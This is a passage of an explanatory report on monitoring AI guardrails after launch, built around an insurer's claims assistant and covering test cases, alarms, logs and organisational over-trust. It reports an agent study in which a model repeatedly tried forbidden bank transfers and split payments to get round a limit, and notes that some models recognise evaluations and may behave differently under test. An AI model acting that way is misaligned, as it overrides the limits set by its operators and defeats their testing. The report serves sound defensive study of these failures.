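After choosing the rule, the insurer turns blocking back on and runs all its test cases through the assembled product, with the layers in the same order and at the same settings as in the version customers will use. If the insurer used the recorded verdicts to predict 24 misses among the 400 forbidden requests, but the product lets through 35, the layers are affecting one another or someone has connected them wrongly. The insurer's two adaptive testers then try to get past the assembled product too, because a fraudster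 will face all the layers at once.

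## Checking safeguards after launch

The insurer launches its assistant with the old filter and the new rule on dates of loss, and expects about 30 forbidden requests a month to get through. That estimate applies to one version of the product, tested on conversations from before the launch. Since then, the vendor may have updated the filter or the main model, and the insurer's staff may have edited the system prompt or the rulebook. A winter storm can also bring thousands of first-time claimants, and people who make false claims learn which wordings work.

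*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the difficulties that practitioners report, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops held by the US standards agency NIST. Workshop participants struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before they went live. The paper found wide agreement that organisations should monitor AI systems after launch, but few validated methods for doing so.

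### Which model version answered

A deployer may not get the model it asks for. In a study comparing safeguards for AI agents' actions, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges and sent it the actions in 112 batches. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead in 50 of them. Twelve of these switches followed a refusal, and two left other signs in the transcript. In the other 36, the switch was visible only in the model-name field of each response. Yang doesn't speculate about the cause.

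The switches also happened more often in some collections than in others. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the collection covering cloud systems, but only 32% of those in the collection developers had used to tune the rules. A deployer with the same problem could end up testing one model on familiar cases while another model judges the riskiest ones.

Some model names are aliases that don't identify a version, and the vendor can point them at a different model at any time. Yang requested the alias "deepseek-chat" from DeepSeek, and a model called deepseek-v4-flash answered all 1,638 calls. A deployer should request a dated version if the vendor offers one, log the model name in every response, and set an alarm for any change. If a guardrail's responses don't include a version, the deployer has to detect updates from the guardrail's behaviour.

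Upgrading the model behind a safeguard can greatly change the balance between missed dangerous actions and false alarms, even if the deployer doesn't change a threshold. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 dangerous actions, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. The newer model raised only 4 false alarms on 379 harmless actions, compared with 76 for the older one.

Keeping the same model version doesn't keep the error rates constant, however. In an earlier run, which its operator also recorded as using Sonnet 4.6, the judge raised 6 false alarms instead of 76 on the same 379 actions. The two runs used different instructions and delivered the actions differently. Reorganising how a product calls its guardrail, which an engineer may consider routine, can change the verdicts as much as a new model does.

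### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents. A company can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention rule to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label. In January and February 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some of these emails anyway. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

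According to Office365ITPros, customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft issued a service alert on 3 February. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft identified the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. In the alert, Microsoft described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages". The Stack suggests that because of this bland wording, few people noticed the alert until the news site BleepingComputer covered the fault two weeks later.

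A week after the alert, Microsoft dated the fault to 21 January. The Stack could not establish whether that was when the fault began or when the first complaint arrived, so Copilot may have been reading labelled emails before then. On 18 February Microsoft was still contacting some affected customers. TechInformed reported that the fix had reached most affected systems by 20 February, but found no public figure for how many customers or emails were involved.

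In a reply to the press quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that Copilot had returned content from emails the user had written, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Microsoft also acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the emails. It did not answer The Stack's questions about whether data had left customers' organisations or crossed boundaries within them.

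If Microsoft's account is complete, the harm was probably small. The guardrail still failed, because customers had set the rule to keep labelled text out of Copilot no matter who was asking. A customer that checked only for leaks between employees would have missed the failure.

A customer could have found the fault with a test that takes a few minutes. An Office365ITPros article describes such a test, in which its author sent an email labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. The fix had already reached the author's organisation by then. Microsoft listed the organisation as affected, but the author had noticed nothing until a reader mentioned the problem.

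The same test on 22 January should have exposed the fault, because the sender's copy of the email sits in Sent Items. A test using an email that existed only in an inbox would have missed it. A customer therefore needs a labelled test email in every folder, just as the insurer's coverage inventory has a row for every path. A customer that ran the test daily could have switched off Copilot's access to email well over a week before Microsoft's alert. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, Underhill (2026) recommends testing documents as well as email, and logging what Copilot reads.

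Coverage can also improve without the customer doing anything. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that from mid-April the rules blocking Copilot would apply to labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a user stored them. Previously the rules had covered only files in Microsoft's online storage, because the software looked up each file's label through its web address. A customer that believed its rule protected every labelled file had been wrong about files stored on laptops. Microsoft postponed the start once and spread the rollout over several weeks, so a customer had to test its own systems to find out when the change had reached them.

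### Known cases in the live product

The insurer can build a similar check from its own test cases. Every day, a program sends 60 of them through the live product from an account with fictitious claims. Forty are forbidden requests that the product blocked at launch, ten are permissible requests that it allowed, and ten send a nonsense word through the paths listed in the coverage inventory. The program compares each verdict with the one from the launch test.

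A few verdicts will change by chance. If each of the 40 forbidden requests has a 1% chance of getting past the guardrail on a given day, three or more will get through on the same day about once every four months, so three is a sensible threshold for an alarm.

Suppose the vendor updates the filter, and it then catches only half as many forbidden requests as before. The rule on dates of loss would stop some of the requests it misses, but about 12 of the 40 would get through, and the insurer would know within a day.

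The insurer can use these cases to detect change but not to estimate a miss rate, because it chose the 40 for having been blocked. The cases also need to look like ordinary traffic. Rao and colleagues note that some models have recognised evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests. The insurer should therefore mark the test conversations in its own records, where neither the filter nor the model can see the mark, and exclude these conversations from its traffic statistics. It should also replace some cases every month, because its engineers or the vendor might start tuning the filter to them.

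### Retests after a change

When the insurer knows a change is coming, it should run a larger test on a copy of the product before customers see the new version.

| Change | How the insurer learns of it | What it tests again |
|---|---|---|
| New main model | Vendor's notice, or the model name in each response | All cases through the whole product, then the adaptive testers |
| New filter version | Release notes, or the daily cases | The threshold on the development set, then all cases |
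| Edited system prompt | Its own release process | All cases through the whole product |
| New rule in the rulebook | Its own release process | Newly labelled cases for that rule, then all cases |
| New language, file type or tool | Its own release process | The coverage inventory, then new cases for that path |
| Different customers | Its monthly review of conversations | New cases from recent traffic |

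The insurer should compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old version missed 24 of the 400 forbidden requests and the new one misses 28. That small increase could result from the new version catching 16 of the old misses and missing 20 requests that the old one caught. If most of those 20 are in Spanish, the insurer has a new problem that it couldn't see from the totals.

### Alarms and logs

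The filter and the rule on dates of loss together block about 2,270 conversations a month, or roughly 75 a day. Most teams would investigate a sudden rise, because wrongly blocked customers complain. A fall may mean that a safeguard has stopped working, though it can look like good news. If the insurer's filter stopped running, blocks would roughly halve, so the insurer should set an alarm for falls as well as rises.

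This alarm can't detect every serious failure. In the example of the filter that loses half its catches, forbidden requests getting through would rise from 30 a month to about 170. Yet blocks would fall only from about 75 a day to 71, because most blocks are false alarms and those would continue. The block count wouldn't reveal this failure, since chance alone would usually move it anywhere between 58 and 92 a day, but the daily test cases would.

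A fall in the number of blocked messages can also mean that a filter has improved. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Lee (2026) reported that Azure's filter had begun to allow messages it used to block as highly violent, although Lee's team at LG Electronics had not changed its settings. The two examples were requests for news about information technology and about Yemen, so the filter may have stopped blocking harmless messages by mistake. Microsoft's support staff recommended filter settings, which resolved the case, but did not explain publicly what had changed. A team with labelled cases could have checked whether the filter had also begun to allow messages it should block.

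Someone also has to act on the alarm. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants were unsure what to do once a monitor had detected an anomaly. The insurer can decide its response in advance. For example, if blocks fall by 40% in a day, it could require staff approval for every change to a claim until an engineer finds the cause.

Logs are the best way to find conversations that no safeguard inspected, such as those that went through because the filter timed out. The insurer should start from the main model's log and look for a matching filter verdict for every message, because the filter's log doesn't record text that never reached it. If the model answered 100,000 conversations and the filter returned verdicts on 99,400, 600 went unchecked.

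Rao and colleagues report that logs from systems with many components are hard to combine. The insurer can make this easier by giving each conversation an identifier that every component records, along with the verdict, score, version and time taken. It should count timeouts separately from missing records, because a timeout usually means that the filter was slow, while a missing record may mean that an engineer has added a path that bypasses the filter.

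### Estimating how many violations get through

To find out how many violations are getting through now, someone has to examine conversations that the safeguards allowed. The correct labels for live traffic are often delayed, costly or unavailable, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. For example, the insurer's fraud investigators may take months to reject a claim.

Suppose 45 of 100,000 allowed conversations contain a reply that breaks policy, compared with the roughly 30 expected from the launch test. If staff read 1,000 of them at random, they have a 64% chance of finding no violations. They would have to read about 34,000 to estimate the number to within 50% of its true value.

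A random 1,000 is still worth reading each month. If the filter failed completely, about three of the 1,000 would break policy, and staff would have a 96% chance of reading at least one. Staff may also find a kind of violation that nobody had thought to test for.

The insurer could instead have a language model grade all 100,000 conversations. Suppose this grader has a sensitivity (detection rate) of 90% and a specificity of 98%, so its false alarm rate is 2%.

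| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks policy | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Permissible | 1,999 | 97,956 | 99,955 |
| Total | about 2,040 | about 97,960 | 100,000 |

The grader flags about 2% of the conversations, but only one in fifty of those flagged contains a violation. If the insurer reported the flag rate as its violation rate, it would overstate the true rate 45-fold.

Chouldechova and colleagues' correction for a judge's errors applies to this grader too. In terms of sensitivity and specificity, it is:

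true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the insurer, this gives

(0.0204 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.00045

or 45 in 100,000.

The formula works well when violations are common, but here it depends on knowing the specificity almost perfectly. If the true specificity were 97.9% and the insurer still used 98%, the formula would return 159 violations instead of 45, and if it were 98.1%, minus 69. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 75,000 labelled permissible conversations. Even if the insurer knew the specificity exactly, chance variation in the number of false flags would give the estimate a margin of error of about 100 either way.

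Specificity can also change between measurements. The judge that raised six false alarms in one of Yang's runs and 76 in another had a specificity of 98% in the first run and 80% in the second. If the true rate were 10%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity would move the estimate only to 10.1%.

The insurer should therefore have staff check the flags. Reading all 2,040 would take 68 hours at two minutes each, and staff would find about 40 real violations. Dividing 40 by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimated total of about 45 violations, which no longer depends on the specificity. Staff could instead read a random 500 flags and expect to find ten violations, but the estimated total would then range from about 25 to 83.

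The insurer should also measure the grader's sensitivity on forbidden requests that its safeguards are known to have missed. A figure measured on all kinds of forbidden request is probably too high for conversations that have already got past two safeguards, since requests that defeat one safeguard tend to defeat others. If the grader catches only half of these harder cases, 40 confirmed violations mean that about 80 got through.

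Targeted sampling is another way to avoid reading thousands of harmless conversations. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations involve a change to a claim, and that these contain 36 of the 45 violations. If staff read 1,000 of the 5,000, they should find about seven, compared with an average of less than one in a random 1,000. To estimate the total, the insurer scales up each group separately:

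estimated violations = Σ (conversations in the group × share of the group's sample that breaks policy)

Staff read one in five of the conversations about claim changes, so each violation they find there counts as five. The insurer still has to sample the other 95,000 conversations, or it would be assuming that they contain no violations. The estimate for those conversations will be imprecise, but a sudden cluster of violations among them would show that the insurer has been targeting the wrong conversations.

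### Counting blocked attempts

The insurer should count more than completed violations. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two open models control of a simulated bank account. The models were not allowed to transfer more than $1,000 at a time or to split a larger payment to get round the limit. The requests were ordinary business tasks rather than attacks. In one set of runs the software blocked forbidden transfers, and in another it recorded them but let them go through.

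The study distinguishes the attempt rate, the share of cases in which a model tried to make a forbidden transfer, from the effect rate, the share in which one went through. On tasks that needed some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 had an attempt rate of 82% in the blocking runs and an effect rate of 41% in the permissive runs.

The 82% and 41% violation rates come from separate runs, and nothing blocked the model in the runs that produced the 41%, so the gap doesn't show that a guardrail stopped half the attempts. The gap may even be an artefact of different denominators. Yu and colleagues describe 50 cases per condition but give 100 as the sample size for this comparison, and 41 violations would be 82% of 50 and 41% of 100.

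The attempt rate is informative by itself. In the blocking runs, the model tried to break the rules in 82% of cases, but a monitor that counted only completed transfers above the limit would have recorded none. The limit provided all the protection, so anyone who loosened it because no bad transfer had gone through would have removed that protection.

The study also shows why a model needs retesting when it gets a new tool. Given the same prompts, Llama 3.1 broke no rules when it could only reply in text. With the transfer tool, it attempted or completed a violation in 63% of even the plainest cases. Newer models may do much better, but a deployer can't infer that from testing only what its model writes.

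In the insurer's product, the rule on dates of loss stops about 45 forbidden changes a month that the filter has missed. If that number tripled to 135, the number of false dates entering the claims system might not change. The rise would still need explaining, because the filter may have deteriorated, a new main model may be proposing such changes more often, or a group of fraudsters may have found the assistant. It would also make any failure of the rule more serious, since a day's outage would let through four or five forbidden changes instead of one or two. To get these figures, staff have to check a sample of the blocked changes, because the rule also stops about 800 permissible conversations a month.

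The insurer should count attempts by customer as well as in total. Twenty blocked changes from 20 customers probably reflect confusion about the form, while 20 from one account in an afternoon suggest that someone is looking for wording that gets past the safeguard. In that case, the insurer can send the account's later requests to staff before one succeeds.

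## Why organisations overestimate their safeguards

Before its test, the insurer's team believed that the filter missed 5% of forbidden requests, but it missed 15%. Interviews with people who build products on language models suggest several ways a team can make this mistake. Research on disasters in other industries suggests more, though it applies to guardrails only by analogy. Nobody appears to have measured a deployer's trust gap alongside any of these causes, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

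### Testing without measuring

Many teams have never measured their safeguards' miss rate. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people building language models into Microsoft products, then emailed a survey to 12,878 Microsoft employees. They received 332 responses, 182 of them about language models. In the survey, 36.3% reported that teams lacked proper evaluation mechanisms or used them inconsistently. Fewer than 3% of those emailed responded, so this figure may not represent developers at Microsoft or elsewhere.

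In the same survey, 44.2% of respondents had adopted extensive guardrails, and nearly all of them found the guardrails at least somewhat useful. A developer can reach that opinion without knowing what a guardrail misses. Privacy rules often stopped Microsoft's teams from reading customers' conversations, so they couldn't look for what the guardrails missed, but they heard about wrongful blocks. One team learned that its feature was blocking too much when a customer complained about it online.

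Nahar and colleagues warn that guardrails can create a "false sense of security". Their example is an engineer who described three levels of guardrail: the model's training, the instructions in its prompt, and a filter on inputs and outputs. The researchers count only the filter as a real guardrail. This is weak evidence of over-trust, because the first two levels provide some protection and the engineer may only have used "guardrail" loosely. The engineer would be seriously mistaken, though, to think that three independent checks protected users from harm.

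Even a team that collects evaluation results may not know what to do with them. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap*, a paper at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The practitioners worked in organisations ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500, and 17 of them had trouble turning results into improvements. A poor score might come from the prompt, the model, its settings or the documents it retrieved, and the score alone didn't identify which.

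One participant asked colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of whether its answers follow from the source documents. The best answer she got was that they would monitor trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another participant described colleagues launching with known faults because the findings came late and without a solution. In such a company, a test might not correct anyone's beliefs, because engineers would file the result and executives would keep using the old figure.

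Twelve of the 19 began with "vibe checks", informally trying out a product and judging whether its answers seem right. Van der Maden and colleagues defend these checks as a necessary adaptation to language models. Vendors build the models for general use, the same prompt can produce different answers, and users disagree about which answers are good. One team did not learn that its chatbot sounded patronising until a young Black woman tried it, and a standard metric would probably have missed the problem.

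The defence is convincing for discovering kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. It is weaker for guardrails, which return a verdict that people can compare with a written rule. Neither a handful of informal attempts nor a vendor's demonstration can establish a miss rate. The insurer should use informal checks to find new kinds of request for its test set, and use the test to estimate the miss rate.

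The CHI study covers product quality in general and relies on participants' descriptions of their own practices. The researchers recruited through professional networks, so they may have reached people unusually interested in evaluation. The paper also misquotes the Microsoft survey by giving 36.3% as the share of teams that had proper evaluation mechanisms, when 36.3% of respondents reported lacking them.

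An auditor can ask the team for its filter's miss rate, the number of cases used to measure it, and what the team changed after the last test. A team that offers only examples of successful blocks probably hasn't measured what gets through.

### Safeguards that exist only in the plan

A company may also count safeguards it has discussed but never built. Nearly all of the 25 security staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (August 2026) recommended document retrieval, but only one mentioned using it. Participants also proposed fine-tuning (training a model further on their own data), but none had done it. Almost all thought hosting models on their own machines would easily prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models at work.

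These participants may have known which safeguards they lacked. The researchers had asked them to draw an ideal workflow and suggest ways to reduce its risks, so someone who suggested retrieval wasn't claiming to have it. Some also explained that they had too little data or expertise for fine-tuning. The study therefore shows a gap between what people recommend and what they use, but not over-trust. Over-trust could develop later, for example if an executive read the recommendations in a planning document and assumed that engineers had carried them out.

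To check for this, an auditor can take every safeguard named in the launch documents and ask for a log entry from the past week that shows it working. The insurer's coverage inventory makes this quick, because it should list each safeguard beside the path it protects.

### Figures from someone else's test

The insurer's team took its 5% from the vendor's advertised detection rate. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from industrial disasters to AI and warn that an organisation gets a false sense of control if it accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a component rarely fails. The component may rarely fail in the manufacturer's tests but fail more often in the product that uses it.

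They use the Boeing 737 MAX to show how this can happen. Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and argued to regulators that its successful use in a military tanker, the KC-46, was enough evidence that it was safe. But the MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences. After fatal crashes, authorities grounded the fleet for well over a year.

A deployer that accepts a vendor's benchmark is in a similar position to the regulators. Even if the vendor has hidden nothing, the deployer can create important differences between the benchmark and its own deployment by choosing another threshold, serving customers in another language or adding a rule about burst pipes. The analogy is limited because Kroll and colleagues present the case mainly as an example of business pressure, which they say led Boeing to suppress many safety activities. We therefore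 can't tell from the case how much harm came from relying on the tanker's record and how much from the pressure to finish the aircraft.

A deployer may also use a vendor's figure without believing it. A small company with no labelled cases has nothing better to put in its launch paper, and its engineers may privately expect a much higher miss rate. An auditor should trace the figure back to the test that produced it and ask which version, threshold and kind of traffic that test used. If nobody on the team knows, the team has no basis for applying the figure to its own product.

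### Checks that everyone leaves to someone else

When several companies and departments share responsibility for a product, each can assume that another has checked it. In the insurer's case, nobody checks the filter or what it lets through, because the vendor expects the insurer to test the filter on its own traffic, the engineers assume the vendor has already tested it, and the executive expects the claims staff to catch whatever it misses.

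A security chief in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* also asked who would be responsible if a language model made a mistake, whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor. In the public dispute over the Kumma bear, it was similarly unclear whether the vendor or the toymaker was responsible.

Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations shift responsibility onto the person at the end of the process. In 2018, an automated Uber car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had failed too. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. An organisation that treats such a person as its last safeguard may overestimate how many failures that person can catch.

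Dividing the work isn't a mistake in itself. A vendor usually knows more than an insurer about training classifiers. Kroll and colleagues note that organisations with strong safety records often give people overlapping duties. These organisations also make clear who is accountable for each decision. Amer and colleagues say that their proof about perfect guardrails doesn't relieve individuals or institutions of responsibility for the risks.

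An auditor can ask the vendor, the engineers and the claims staff separately who would notice if the filter stopped reading scanned letters. If each group names one of the others, probably nobody would notice.

### Pressure to launch

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews five years of research on how companies try to develop AI responsibly. Nearly all the papers it covers mention that this work gets less organisational support than building and deploying AI. In many of the studies, product teams or model developers set the timelines and budgets, which left unrealistically little time to evaluate fairness or privacy. Guardrail testing may also get too little time, although the review's findings on evaluation time don't cover it specifically.

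Pressure to launch leads to over-trust when it affects what people measure or report. A team with two days for testing, for instance, may try only typed messages in English and then describe the result as the product's miss rate. If the insurer's executive launches under pressure but knows that the filter misses 15%, the decision may be reckless, but the trust gap is zero.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies design internal evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, when they should design them to find as many failures as possible. It concludes that self-evaluation is structurally incapable of ensuring safety, but it bases this on an argument about incentives and does not compare internal and external tests. Some developers do publish unflattering results, as Yang did for the rule layer.

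*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some indirect evidence about competition. Pairs of participants played a game about developing a technology. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

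The researchers had planned to test whether players behaved more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind in the race also tended to choose it more often, but this result was less robust, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two fullest models.

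The analogy with a company's launch decision is loose, because the participants were individuals in a game and had no safeguard to misjudge. The experiment suggests that competition can make people accept more risk, but it provides no evidence that competition makes them underestimate that risk.

An auditor should find out whether a test result has ever delayed a launch or changed a product. If none has, the tests may have been too easy, or managers may have ignored them. The auditor can tell which by comparing the original test plan with the tests the team had time to run.

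### Compliance for show

Companies sometimes carry out safety procedures mainly to have a record of them. Kroll and colleagues, quoting the accounting scholar Michael Power, call such procedures "expensive but meaningless rituals". A large file of irrelevant documents can be worse than none, because it can hide a risk that a short report would have made obvious.

Silicon Valley Bank shows how an organisation can adjust its paperwork to avoid an unwelcome result. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss because rates had risen, which set off the run that destroyed it.

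A deployer could do something similar with its labels. Suppose the insurer requires a miss rate below 10%, and the deployer's test finds 60 misses among 400 forbidden requests. If staff reclassify 25 of the misses as "unknown" because the conversations don't contain enough evidence to decide, 35 misses remain among 375 requests. The miss rate falls from 15% to 9.3% without any change to the filter.

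Some of those corrections might be right, so the auditor should check whether staff also reviewed the requests that the guardrail caught. The auditor can also compare the dates of any changes to labels, exclusions or targets with the dates of failed tests. If the changes always follow a failure and always improve the result, that is a strong sign that the team is trying to improve the reported figure rather than reduce the risk.

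The people who fill in the forms may know how little the forms mean. The greater danger is to an executive or customer who reads only the completed form and takes it as evidence that the safeguard works.

### When repeated escapes seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite some engineers' warnings against launching in cold weather. A rubber seal failed in the cold, and the shuttle broke apart. Earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals, and people had gradually come to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", which Kroll and colleagues describe as accepting a degraded state as normal because it has had no immediate visible consequences.

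The same could happen with a filter that sometimes times out. At the failure rate assumed earlier, about 15 forbidden requests would skip the insurer's filter in six months. If each has a 2% chance of causing a loss that the insurer notices, the chance that it notices none is

0.98¹⁵ = 74%

By then, the engineers who urgently investigated the first timeout may have muted the alarm. Yet 15 escapes without a noticed loss are weak evidence of safety. By the calculation for clean test results, each escape could still have up to an 18% chance of causing a noticeable loss. The 15 escapes also provide no evidence about losses the insurer wouldn't notice, such as paying a false claim.

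A manager in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* predicted a similar drift in security work. Staff would skip a review because the model had been right so far, then skip it again, until the model was making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they already didn't always verify a model's output.

Relaxing a control after a good record can be reasonable. If the insurer had checked 3,000 timeouts and found no forbidden requests, it could justify making the alarm less urgent. An auditor should therefore look for alarms the team has muted and incidents closed as "known issues", then ask what evidence supported each decision, because a lack of known problems is weak evidence if nobody has looked for them.

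### Relying too much on automation

Human-factors researchers call excessive reliance on automation "misuse", a term that Parasuraman and Riley defined in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Bainbridge had described part of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a machine does most of a task, the person left to supervise it gets less practice and finds it harder to stay attentive, yet must take over when something unusual happens. Kroll and colleagues cite Bainbridge to argue that people are generally ineffective backups to automation.

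The insurer's claims staff could face this problem if they had to approve hundreds of changes a day that the filter had already allowed. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, participants rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks from language models. They blamed it on time pressure, fatigue, growing familiarity and feeling less accountable for decisions shared with a machine. These are their own explanations, and the study didn't measure how often anyone accepted a wrong answer.

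Staff may also skip checks because they have correctly concluded that most find nothing, or because managers give them too little time. The insurer can measure how often staff miss forbidden changes by adding some, on fictitious claims, to the approval queue. If staff approve 12 of 40, the review misses about 30%, and the insurer should use that figure when deciding how much to rely on staff. Approvals that take only a few seconds each are also a warning sign, and checking for them takes less work than running this test.

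### Taking more risk because a safeguard exists

A safeguard can also make people less careful, an effect known as risk compensation. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, causing about as many deaths as the equipment prevented. In 1982, the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed more generally that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they accept.

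Researchers still dispute how much of a safeguard's benefit is lost because people take less care when they feel protected. Cohen and Einav, in a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, found that wearing belts reduced traffic deaths and found no significant evidence that it made people drive less carefully. A safeguard may therefore lose all, some or none of its benefit in this way, and a deployer can't predict which from studies of car drivers.

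For the insurer, risk compensation might mean loosening the filter after adding the rule on dates of loss. Suppose the team raises the filter's threshold to reduce wrongful blocks, which doubles the filter's misses. If the rule still stops 60% of what the filter misses, the monthly figures are:

| | Filter misses | Rule stops | Forbidden requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 75 | – | 75 |
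| Filter and rule | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| Looser filter and rule | 150 | 90 | 60 |

The share of the benefit lost is

(60 − 30) ÷ (75 − 30) = 67%

If the filter's miss rate rose to 37.5%, the insurer would be back at 75 a month and the rule's whole benefit would be gone.

The team over-trusts its safeguards if it loosens the filter and still believes that only 30 requests get through. Loosening the filter isn't over-trust if the team has measured the new total and accepts it, because the insurer might reasonably exchange some of the extra protection for fewer wrongful blocks.

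Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, suggest that developers may weaken the checks that prevent an AI agent's mistakes if software can easily undo those mistakes. The developers' users would face fewer interruptions, but other people would be harmed by the repeated failures. Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured it in live systems with several agents.

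There also appears to be no published measurement of how much a new guardrail makes teams that deploy language models less attentive or leads them to relax other precautions. A large company could measure this by introducing a guardrail to some teams a few months before others, then comparing the teams' thresholds, review times and permissions. An auditor of a single product can at least list what the team relaxed in the months after adding each safeguard.

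### Remedies that match the causes

Independent testers can help when launch pressure distorts the tests. The insurer could have its audit department choose the tester and receive the results, so that nobody with a launch deadline decides what to test. Appointing a critic may achieve little on its own. Kroll and colleagues cite team experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent wasn't sincere. Sincere dissent also failed at NASA, because the engineers who objected couldn't stop the launch. A tester therefore needs access to the product, protection from retaliation and some power over the launch decision.

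If the problem is divided responsibility or safeguards that exist only on paper, each safeguard needs a named owner. The insurer can add an owner column to its coverage inventory. The owner keeps the latest test result and has the authority to send claim changes to staff if the safeguard fails, because otherwise they would be blamed for failures they couldn't act on.

Near-miss reports can stop a team from getting used to warning signs. About 45 times a month, a forbidden change gets past the insurer's filter and is stopped only by the rule on dates of loss. Each of these is a near miss. Bhatia and Neuman propose permanently lowering an agent's reputation score whenever software has to undo one of its actions, even if no harm remains. The insurer shouldn't treat its staff this way, because people who expect a penalty for reporting near misses will report fewer of them. Kroll and colleagues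 point to aviation and medicine, which have systems that protect people who report hazards.

The most direct remedy for borrowed figures, compliance for show and risk compensation is to make approval depend on local results. Kroll and colleagues describe a precedent in site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running. Leaders agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and engineers can delay a new feature when failures exceed that limit. Leaders can often override the limit, but the engineering culture discourages this and requires a written review afterwards.

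According to the discipline's standard textbook, such a limit removes politics from the negotiation. Kroll and colleagues reply that it moves the politics earlier, to when leaders set the limit. The limit would still help the insurer, because its executive would have to choose an acceptable miss rate before seeing the result. Approval should lapse when the filter, the main model or the threshold changes, so that a team can't use an old test to justify loosening a safeguard.

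The evidence that these remedies work is mostly indirect. Kroll and colleagues draw on organisations that failed and others that stayed safe despite unreliable technology, but such cases can't show how often companies with the same habits avoid disaster. Kroll and colleagues also warn that any of these practices can become a hazard if people think it has solved the problem. The insurer can check its remedies by recording the team's forecasts before every test. If the trust gap is still 10 points after a year of near-miss reports, either nobody is reading the reports or they leave out the failures that matter.

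## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Before the insurer's executive can choose an acceptable miss rate, someone must work out what a miss costs. Suppose the insurer wants its assistant to refund premiums. The rule on dates of loss can't stop a forbidden refund, so the team adds the language-model judge it considered earlier. The team then sends 400 forbidden refund requests through the whole product, and 36 get past every layer, which is a joint miss rate of 9%.

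### From a miss rate to a loss

expected monthly loss = forbidden requests × joint miss rate × probability that a miss causes harm × average loss when it does

The insurer expects 500 forbidden refund requests a month, so about 45 would get through. A refund costs money as soon as the assistant pays it, so the probability of harm is 1. If the average forbidden refund is £2,000, the expected loss is

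500 × 0.09 × 1 × £2,000 = £90,000 a month

For other harms the probability is lower. If the assistant reveals a stranger's address, most people who see it will do nothing with it. The insurer can estimate that probability by following up past misses, although it will find only the losses that came to light.

| | Best estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests a month | 500 | 800 |
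| Joint miss rate | 9% | 12.2% |
| Probability that a miss causes harm | 100% | 100% |
| Average loss | £2,000 | £3,000 |
| Expected loss a month | £90,000 | about £293,000 |

Only the miss rate comes from a test, and its high estimate is the upper end of the 95% interval. The number of requests is a guess, because nobody can yet ask the assistant for a refund, and the feature may attract people who would never have phoned the call centre. The high total is pessimistic because three figures would have to be high at once. If each high estimate has a 2.5% chance of being too low, the high total has at most a 7.5% chance of being too low.

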